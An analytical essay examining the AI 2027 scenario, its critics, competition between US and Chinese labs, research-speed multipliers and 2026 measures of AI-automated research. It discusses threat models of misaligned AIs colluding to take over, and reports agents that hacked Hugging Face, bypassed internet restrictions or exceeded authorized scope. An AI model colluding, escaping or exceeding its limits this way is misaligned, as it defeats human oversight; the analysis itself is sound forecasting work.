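Even if defences are possible, people may not build them in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for many years, asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. That's a fair question for anyone who expects defensive AI to arrive first, although a company with a superintelligence and an obvious enemy would have a much stronger motive to build defences.

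R1 and its successors support Vitalik's hope that defenders will have models close to the best public ones, but they don't show that those models would be trustworthy or that anyone would install the air filters. His arguments about biology and hacking don't depend on DeepSeek.

### Would more developers make the world safer?

Vitalik's hope depends on there being several strong AIs that don't all have the same goals. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that even hundreds of leading companies might not be enough, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. AIs also already pick up one another's behaviour from text that ends up in their training data. If the best AIs were all allies, they could also fail to produce the defensive technology Vitalik is counting on, or produce poor versions of it.

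Demski's point is more serious because Chinese laboratories reuse one another's designs, and several have allegedly trained models on Claude's answers. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, helps a laboratory catch up by making its model behave more like the other one. A distilled model probably won't inherit all its teacher's goals, but it is a less independent check on the teacher than a model built separately. So the number of strong models released since R1 probably overstates how many independent AIs there are.

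Finnveden worried that if several superintelligent AIs all had bad goals, they would have good reason to make a deal to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. AI 2027 ends this way, with OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs cooperating. Adding more companies wouldn't prevent such a deal if none of them had a trustworthy AI.

Davidson asked why the AIs would cooperate with one another and not with people. Only one of them would need to inform on the rest. People could offer that AI a share of future wealth through courts and contracts, which people had reasons to respect. AIs plotting a takeover would have little reason to trust one another, because they would be lying and breaking the law. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning. The AI might not ask for much if extra resources were worth less and less to it.

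Finnveden favours trying such deals but doesn't expect them to be reliable. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that people would make a large enough offer, even if one would prevent a takeover. AIs could arrange to keep some bargaining power over one another after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. People might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, thought any deal between people and a superintelligence would be worthless, because people couldn't enforce it.

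Davidson's argument gives a reason to prefer several companies even if most of them fail to make their AIs safe. The argument holds only if at least one AI would rather partner with people than with the other AIs, and nothing released so far, including R1, can show whether one would.

### Are the Chinese competitors written to lose?

A blogger who writes as SE Gyges makes a more hostile criticism in *agi probably not 2027* (2025), reading AI 2027 as something like an OpenAI business plan. In Gyges's reading of the scenario, Chinese AI always turns out misaligned (with goals its makers didn't intend), and only American AI has a chance of being safe. In the slowdown ending, the American government closes OpenBrain's domestic competitors and helps OpenBrain buy their chips. Gyges finds it suspicious that making AI safe and making America win always require the same things.

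Another reader wrote a point-by-point response. Kokotajlo appears to have told the reader to post it without his endorsement, because he was ill and hadn't had time to read it, though he expected to agree with most of it. The reader argued that China loses because it has much less compute, not because its researchers are worse or its motives are bad. The reader also pointed out that OpenBrain's AI is just as dangerous as DeepCent's in the race ending, and that if China paused to make its AI safe and America didn't, the Americans could be the ones with the misaligned AI.

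That last possibility is consistent with AI 2027's logic, but neither ending shows it. In the scenario, only the leader has room to slow down, because a follower that paused would fall even further behind. Whichever country the authors put in front therefore gets the only real chance of building safe AI. Gyges is right that the story is unequal in this way, but the inequality follows from the choice of leader. The authors chose an American company because of America's advantage in compute, which has grown since.

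Gyges also doubts that compute matters so much. If it were always decisive, DeepSeek wouldn't be famous and Meta's Llama 4 would be an excellent model. The authors reply that DeepSeek did better because its people designed a better model, whereas in AI 2027 AIs do the designing, so more compute provides more researchers as well as more experiments. This is reasonable for the period when AI does most of the research. Before then, a company can have plenty of chips and use them badly, as Meta did. R1 is the best-known example of a company using fewer chips well.

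Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Gyges took OpenBrain's multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 to mean that it was progressing 50% faster than its competitors, and offered to bet against it. The multiplier compares OpenBrain's rate of progress with what it would be without AI. Gyges accepted the correction but still doubted that coding assistants help that much. The distinction matters for the assumption of a single leading lab because, if every company has assistants about as good as OpenBrain's, they all speed up by about the same amount and the assistants give nobody a lead.

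One reader in the discussion of *agi probably not 2027* thought Gyges was wrong to treat OpenBrain as another name for OpenAI, although AI 2027 makes that easy to do. The same reader criticized the scenario for having one American company pull so far ahead of the others. That criticism has held up better than the accusation of bias, and Lifland now largely agrees with it.

Gyges also complained about how people read the scenario. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Gyges took this as proof that AI 2027 had made officials worry about China instead of safety. Another LessWrong user thought it was a success that a vice-president hadn't ruled out a pause, since Washington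 had been worrying about Chinese competition for years before AI 2027. R1 made that competition look closer, but it had no bearing on whether the authors wrote their Chinese characters fairly.

### Is AI becoming a commodity?

Graylin argues in his Asia Society essay that nobody can hold a decisive lead in AI for long. He is criticizing Washington's strategy, not AI 2027, but both are based on the belief that the first to build a sufficiently powerful AI could gain a lasting advantage. Graylin says there is no finish line, because AI keeps developing in many directions and competitors can copy each advance.

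His examples include the users of Cursor, a coding tool, who changed their favourite model almost every month in 2025, and the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026, which performed within a few percent of the best American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. He says that even the hacking advantage Anthropic's restricted Mythos model seemed to give America was short-lived, because GPT-5.5 was about as good and anyone could use it.

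These examples show that a lead in products tends to be brief, but they are less relevant to a company that has stopped selling its best models. Cursor's users can switch only between models that companies choose to offer, and a withheld model is much harder for Chinese companies to copy cheaply. GPT-5.5 is the best example, because OpenAI matched a model that Anthropic had largely withheld. This is evidence that America has more than one leading company, which is a bigger problem for AI 2027 than cheap models are.

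Graylin's military example is harder to dismiss. The American armed forces can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and he cites reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months could disappear before the military was ready to use it, unless the government was willing to attack China with an untested system. AI 2027 avoids this delay by supposing that OpenBrain's AI is superhuman at politics and persuasion and that officials are afraid of falling behind. That might be enough to speed up military purchasing, but it is an additional assumption.

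He also points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. America didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union either, which counts against Alexander's comparison of superintelligence to nuclear weapons. But in the race ending, an AI pursues its own goals, and the restraint of American leaders in the 1940s is a poor guide to what it would do.

Graylin compares America and China to players in a stag hunt, a game theory problem. Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag and eat for a month. A hunter alone can catch a hare and eat for a week, but will get nothing by going after the stag. Graylin thinks America is chasing the stag (superintelligence) by itself while China collects hares, meaning practical uses of AI in factories, hospitals and schools. He thinks both countries should concentrate on hares for now and pursue the stag together later.

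Graylin's stag hunt comparison assumes that one country can't succeed alone, while AI 2027 assumes that even a single company can. If AI 2027 is right, America's strategy might succeed in building superintelligence, and the danger would come from what the superintelligence did next. Graylin needs a separate argument that a single country would fail, and the speed with which competitors copy released models isn't enough to show that.

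Even a lead too short to win a war could leave enough time to fix a lot of software. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts America's lead at about seven months and argues that this gives companies and the government time to strengthen their defences before similar models spread. Because Chinese companies often publish their weights, those defences would be needed against criminals and other countries as well as China.

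Computing power isn't becoming a commodity as quickly as models are. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough compute to meet demand. Moonshot still planned to give the weights away. If AI systems do most of the research, a laboratory that has an equally good model but can run only a tenth as many copies won't be an equal competitor.

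R1 is probably the best early evidence for Graylin's view of products, since DeepSeek gave away a model that was close to one OpenAI was selling. His arguments about military approval and the lack of a finish line don't depend on R1.

### A story with several superhuman AIs

Kokotajlo often answers critics by asking them to write their own scenario. He suggested that Vitalik spend a page on defences people could start building now, another on where events would depart from AI 2027, and up to three on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over by about 2035. He predicted that the story would run into problems. For example, it might not be possible to build the AI that protects officials from persuasion until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI could already be working against anyone who tried. He made similar requests to Dickson and Davidson.

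Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, an alternative scenario from the authors' own circle, replaces the single leader with several competing superhuman AIs. This is closer to the state of the race in early 2026 than AI 2027's starting point is, and it makes the argument between Davidson and Finnveden much more important. The main worry with one dominant AI is whether it is on people's side, but with several, people also have to worry about which of them will make deals with one another.

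## Does a small gap between released models mean a small gap in automated AI research?

A small gap between released models does not necessarily mean a small gap in automated AI research. A company may have better models than the ones it has released, and the more AI speeds up research, the more progress a one-month lead represents. By autumn 2026 both effects were probably real but modest. American companies had held some models back for weeks or months, and AI was helping their researchers, though apparently not enough to start the self-reinforcing acceleration described in AI 2027.

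### From release dates to internal leads

The correction for holding times that applied to o1 and R1 works for any two laboratories:

*Internal lead = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time*

The public lag is accurate only if both laboratories hold their models for equally long.

The public lag can also shrink without the follower catching up. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The public lag is six months and the internal lead is eight. If the leader had waited until August to release its model, the public lag would have been two months, but the internal lead would still have been eight. If the leader never releases the model, there is no public lag to measure.

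Short lags between releases are the least reliable guide to which laboratory is ahead internally. In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after Gemini's release. If OpenAI had held its model before release for 30 days longer than Google held Gemini, OpenAI would have been a week ahead internally. The best Chinese models were six to eight months behind on the more demanding tests, so differences in holding time are much less likely to change who was in front.

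Kokotajlo and colleagues expected a laboratory's releases to come a few months after its internal results, partly because red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) takes time. They also thought a company still improving a model through further training would have little reason to turn it into a product.

The releases of 2026 show only the minimum time that labs had models before releasing them. OpenAI warned on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, and began rolling it out on 3 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI therefore had Astra for at least 27 days before release, and probably much longer, since it had to train the model first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and had still not made it generally available six months later. In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra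 because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Holding a model back adds to a laboratory's lead in automated research only if the laboratory uses the model for that research. If OpenAI doesn't trust a model enough to sell it, it may also be unable to let the model run experiments safely on its own.

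### What is a four-month lead worth?

A lead of four months is worth four months of human research times the leader's AI R&D progress multiplier. AI 2027 gives a multiplier at each stage of the story:

| Stage in AI 2027 | Multiplier | Human-pace research in four months |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 4 months |
| Early 2026, with Agent-1 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| January 2027, with the latest Agent-1 | 2 | 8 months |
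| January 2027, with Agent-2 | 3 | 12 months |
| March 2027, with Agent-3 | 4 | 16 months |
| August 2027, with a later Agent-3 | 25 | 100 months |
| September 2027, with Agent-4 | 50 | 200 months |

At a multiplier of 25, a rival that relied on human researchers would need more than eight years to repeat what the leader did in four months. The lag between released models could therefore be four months in both 2026 and 2027 but represent very different amounts of research.

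This arithmetic assumes that the leader's multiplier stays the same for the whole four months, and that the lag stays at four months, which means the follower speeds up just as the leader did. It also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, that all progress comes from better algorithms, and that people could keep up their usual pace for eight years without running short of good ideas. None of these assumptions is quite right, and some of the errors are large.

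A follower with weaker AI researchers will fall further behind. In AI 2027, OpenBrain leads DeepCent by two months in August 2027, with a research multiplier of 25 to DeepCent's 10. If those multipliers stayed fixed, OpenBrain would do 25 months' worth of human research every month and DeepCent would do 10. OpenBrain would need 0.6 months to do the extra 15 months' worth, so its lead would grow by 0.6 months every month and reach 3.8 months by November. The scenario's race ending gives a more cautious figure of three months.

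A follower does better if it can copy some of the leader's advances, because it only has to produce the rest itself. If the leader's multiplier is 25 and the follower's is 10, the follower keeps pace by copying 60% of the advances, because the remaining 40% of 25 is 10. Chinese laboratories may well copy that much today, when American companies sell access to their best models, but they could not expect to do so if the leader became as secretive as OpenBrain.

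A follower can also use the leader's AI to do its research. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that China could have sped up its research by nearly 50% by stealing Agent-1 in early 2026, which is all the speedup OpenBrain was getting from AI at that point. If a model is on public sale, a follower would get much the same speedup from a subscription.

The other two assumptions make a lead look more valuable than it is. About half of AI progress has come from growth in compute, which AI researchers don't speed up in the short run. The 100 months are also months of work by a fixed-size workforce, whereas AI companies made their past progress by adding people and chips every year, because each improvement was harder to find than the last.

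A rough calculation can allow for both. Suppose a laboratory's research effort normally triples each year, and its algorithms depend on all the research it has done.

1. In four months of normal growth, that total rises by 44%.
2. With a multiplier of 25, it rises by 25 times as much, or about 1,100%, which makes it 12 times as large as before.
3. At the normal rate, a 12-fold increase takes about 27 months. Four months at a multiplier of 25 are therefore worth 27 months of normal algorithmic progress.
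4. Compute has grown for only four months. If each source accounts for half of progress, the total is the average of 27 and 4, or about 16 months.

| Multiplier | Human-pace research in four months | Normal algorithmic progress | Normal AI progress, including compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 16 months | 11 months | 8 months |
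| 25 | 100 months | 27 months | 16 months |

On these assumptions, a four-month lead in August 2027 would equal about 16 months of progress without AI researchers, which is four times as long, not 25 times. It would equal even less if the leader had already been working at that speed for a while and had used up the easier ideas. But 16 months is still a large gap, close to the 18 months between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

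### How the authors forecast the takeoff

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research supplement behind AI 2027's account of the takeoff, estimates how long AI would take to get from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence. It assumes that the leading company gets no more compute for training.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Median date |
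|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no time at all) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

For each step, they guess how long people would need and divide by the speedup from AI, called the multiplier. Four years of human research would take almost 10 months at a multiplier of 5 and about two months at a multiplier of 25. Because the multiplier rises during the step, the result falls between these figures, with a median of just under four months in their simulation.

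Kokotajlo and Lifland get the first multiplier by looking at how researchers spend their time. A superhuman coder matches a company's best programmer, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human researcher. They guess that this makes writing code about 100 times faster. But researchers also wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The coder speeds those up much less, so research as a whole becomes only five times as fast.

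If the medians are right, a follower four months behind the leader would be one milestone behind for most of 2027. It would get an AI as good as the best human researcher just as the leader got one that was vastly better. A two-month lead would be about half a milestone, which fits Lifland's view that such a lead would be very large in a fast takeoff.

The medians are very uncertain, however. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and in December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. They also include estimates from four other forecasters, who expected the first step to take nearly twice as long. If the takeoff lasted ten years, a four-month lag would hardly matter.

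### Will research keep getting faster?

AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but this loop doesn't have to lead to an explosion. In his AXRP interview, Lifland admits that AI Futures Project's original timelines model wrongly assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the speed of progress, which ignores diminishing returns. He gives the extreme case of an AI that could make today's research a million times faster. If that AI arrived when algorithms were already almost as good as they could be, it would make hardly any progress.

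Correcting the mistake is one reason he now thinks AI is less likely to automate coding by 2027. He doesn't think the takeoff forecast has the same problem, because it compares people and AIs working from the same starting point.

The newer AI Futures Model explicitly includes diminishing returns. It focuses on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and compares two quantities.

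- *M* measures what better software does for research. When software becomes ten times more efficient, research effort grows by a factor of 10 to the power *M*.
- *β* (beta) measures how hard further improvement is. To make software ten times more efficient again, the total amount of research must grow by a factor of 10 to the power *β*.

Progress keeps accelerating if *M* is greater than *β*. Suppose *β* is 1, so each tenfold gain needs ten times as much research as the last. If *M* is 1.5, research goes about 32 times faster after each gain, and the next gain takes about a third as long. If *M* is 0.5, research goes about three times faster, and the next gain takes about three times as long.

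This matters for leads because a steady lag favors the leader only while progress is speeding up. Suppose *M* is 1.5 and successive tenfold gains take 30 months, then 9.5, then 3. A follower that is always four months behind is 13% of a tenfold gain behind at first, then 42%, and then more than a whole one. If *M* is 0.5, the gains take 3 months, then 9.5, then 30, so a follower with the same four-month lag starts more than a tenfold gain behind and ends up almost level in ability.

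Nobody has measured *M* directly. Lifland's team asks people at AI companies how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, then uses AI's record in other fields to estimate how fast it will move through that range. The team estimates *β* from the history of AI progress, using a simulation that begins in the early or mid-2010s. Lifland accepts that both numbers are very uncertain.

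### Why experiments may favor the leader

A laboratory can't replace all of its experiments with thinking. In Lifland's model, even unlimited coding ability makes research only about 15 times faster, because the laboratory still has the same number of chips to test its code on. Better research taste helps more, because an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much out of each experiment.

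Compute and research taste therefore multiply each other. If two laboratories have equally good automated researchers and one can run twice as many experiments, it gets up to twice as much research done. A Chinese laboratory with a fifth of the leader's compute for experiments would need AI with five times better taste to keep up, but a laboratory that is behind will usually have AI with worse taste.

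This should separate America from China much more than it separates the top American companies, which have similar amounts of compute, from each other. It is also the main reason to expect the Chinese lag to grow during a takeoff, even if it has been steady until then.

A follower's one way around this is to look for improvements that take little compute to test. R1-Zero's training method was one of them, but nobody knows how many more there are.

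### How much does AI speed up research now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether AI could yet keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in researchers or chips. They multiply three numbers, and the product must be greater than 1 for this to happen.

1. The first is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year.
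2. The second is the increase in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
3. The third is how far better algorithms raise that score. Making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds 6.5 points, so this number is 6.5.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from what engineers report about their own productivity, that it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. In Lifland's model, this would make *M* about 0.6 and *β* about 1.

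By this estimate, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the 9% has been rising. They don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

The threshold could be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues assume that such use is still a small part of research spending. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year and algorithms aren't improving any faster, each unit of effort achieves less than they assume. Halving their figure for what each unit achieves would double the threshold to about 31%.

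The 9% can also give a rough idea of how unequal laboratories are, although Cunningham and colleagues don't use it this way. In early 2026 the best open model was on average eight ECI points behind the best closed one. If each point adds 9% to research productivity, eight points roughly double it. A laboratory that used only the best open model would get about half as much research from the same people as one with the best closed model. This gap is much larger than a lag of a few months suggests. But a laboratory that can buy or secretly obtain access to the closed model avoids most of it, so a leader would keep the full advantage only with models it withheld.

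Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own research. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

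This growth is fast, but we can't work out Anthropic's multiplier from it. If the percentages are shares of working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while nothing else changed, the work would take 74% as long, a speedup of 1.35 times. If the work at AL3, at least 64% of the total, also went twice as fast, the speedup would be about 2.4 times. Research would speed up by less than that if the experiments took as long as before. According to The Decoder, human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

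OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person still had to step in on over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help saves time, but it is well short of the superhuman coder in AI 2027.

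Other measures give very different answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI reproduced about 20% of the published results on a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 and mastered the test 15 months later. It also says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day by mid-2026 as in 2024, but a line of code written by AI isn't necessarily worth as much as one written by a person.

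The estimates are lower when companies and researchers ask staff directly. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four times.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research is sceptical of the fourfold figure, because it would expect powerful AI much sooner if the figure were true. It wants a third party to survey or interview laboratory staff, preferably in the same way at every company. The blogger Benjamin Todd concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal.

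These estimates suggest that a leading laboratory's multiplier in 2026 was between 1 and 2. Productivity gains are larger than the multiplier because people spend part of the time they save waiting for experiments. At a multiplier of 2, a four-month lead equals eight months of human-pace research, or between five and six months of normal AI progress. Once corrected for holding times, the public lag was still a fairly good guide to the gap between laboratories.

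All this evidence comes from laboratories measuring themselves, which weakens it. Anthropic even used its own models to rate the work for its index. It may want to seem ahead of its competitors and to have regulators take the risk seriously, and both are reasons to report a high number. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to report a low one.

METR (2026) reviewed an earlier attempt, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and decided that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, wording and lack of detail. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, as happens in AI 2027 between early 2026 and mid-2027.

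Outsiders may soon be able to check this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. Cunningham and colleagues would most like laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending among people, data, experiments and AI labor, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

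To compare leads, outsiders would also need these numbers from followers. The figures above all describe American companies, so they give some indication of how much AI helps the leaders, but not of how much less it helps DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### Did the pauses of August and September help followers?

Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in summer 2026 after its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning intended for products for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

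A follower that kept working could have gained up to two weeks on OpenAI, or more if the large run was important. At a multiplier of 1.5, the leader would lose three weeks of human-pace research in those two weeks. That loss is too small to detect in the public lag, because a fraction of a point on a benchmark index can change the measured lag by months.

OpenAI's September pause was potentially more serious. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Models need tools to run experiments, so the pause stopped OpenAI's best models from doing research as well as halting training. If those models had raised OpenAI's multiplier from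 1.5 to 2, OpenAI would lose half a month of human-pace research for every month without them, in addition to any delay in training new ones.

By early October, there was no sign that Chinese laboratories had benefited from the pauses in training. GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in cyber, much as the best open models had before the pauses. But it was too early to tell, because a pause in training delays models that would have come out weeks or months later. Followers that learn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's products would also have to wait longer for new ones.

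OpenAI's American competitors were probably best placed to gain, because they were close enough to OpenAI that a few weeks mattered. Anthropic had paused part of its training, so it may have gained less than a company that carried on as usual.

The same two-week pause would mean far more lost research in AI 2027. At its August 2027 multiplier, OpenBrain would lose almost a year of human-pace research, and its lead over DeepCent, which is only two months, would shrink by two weeks.
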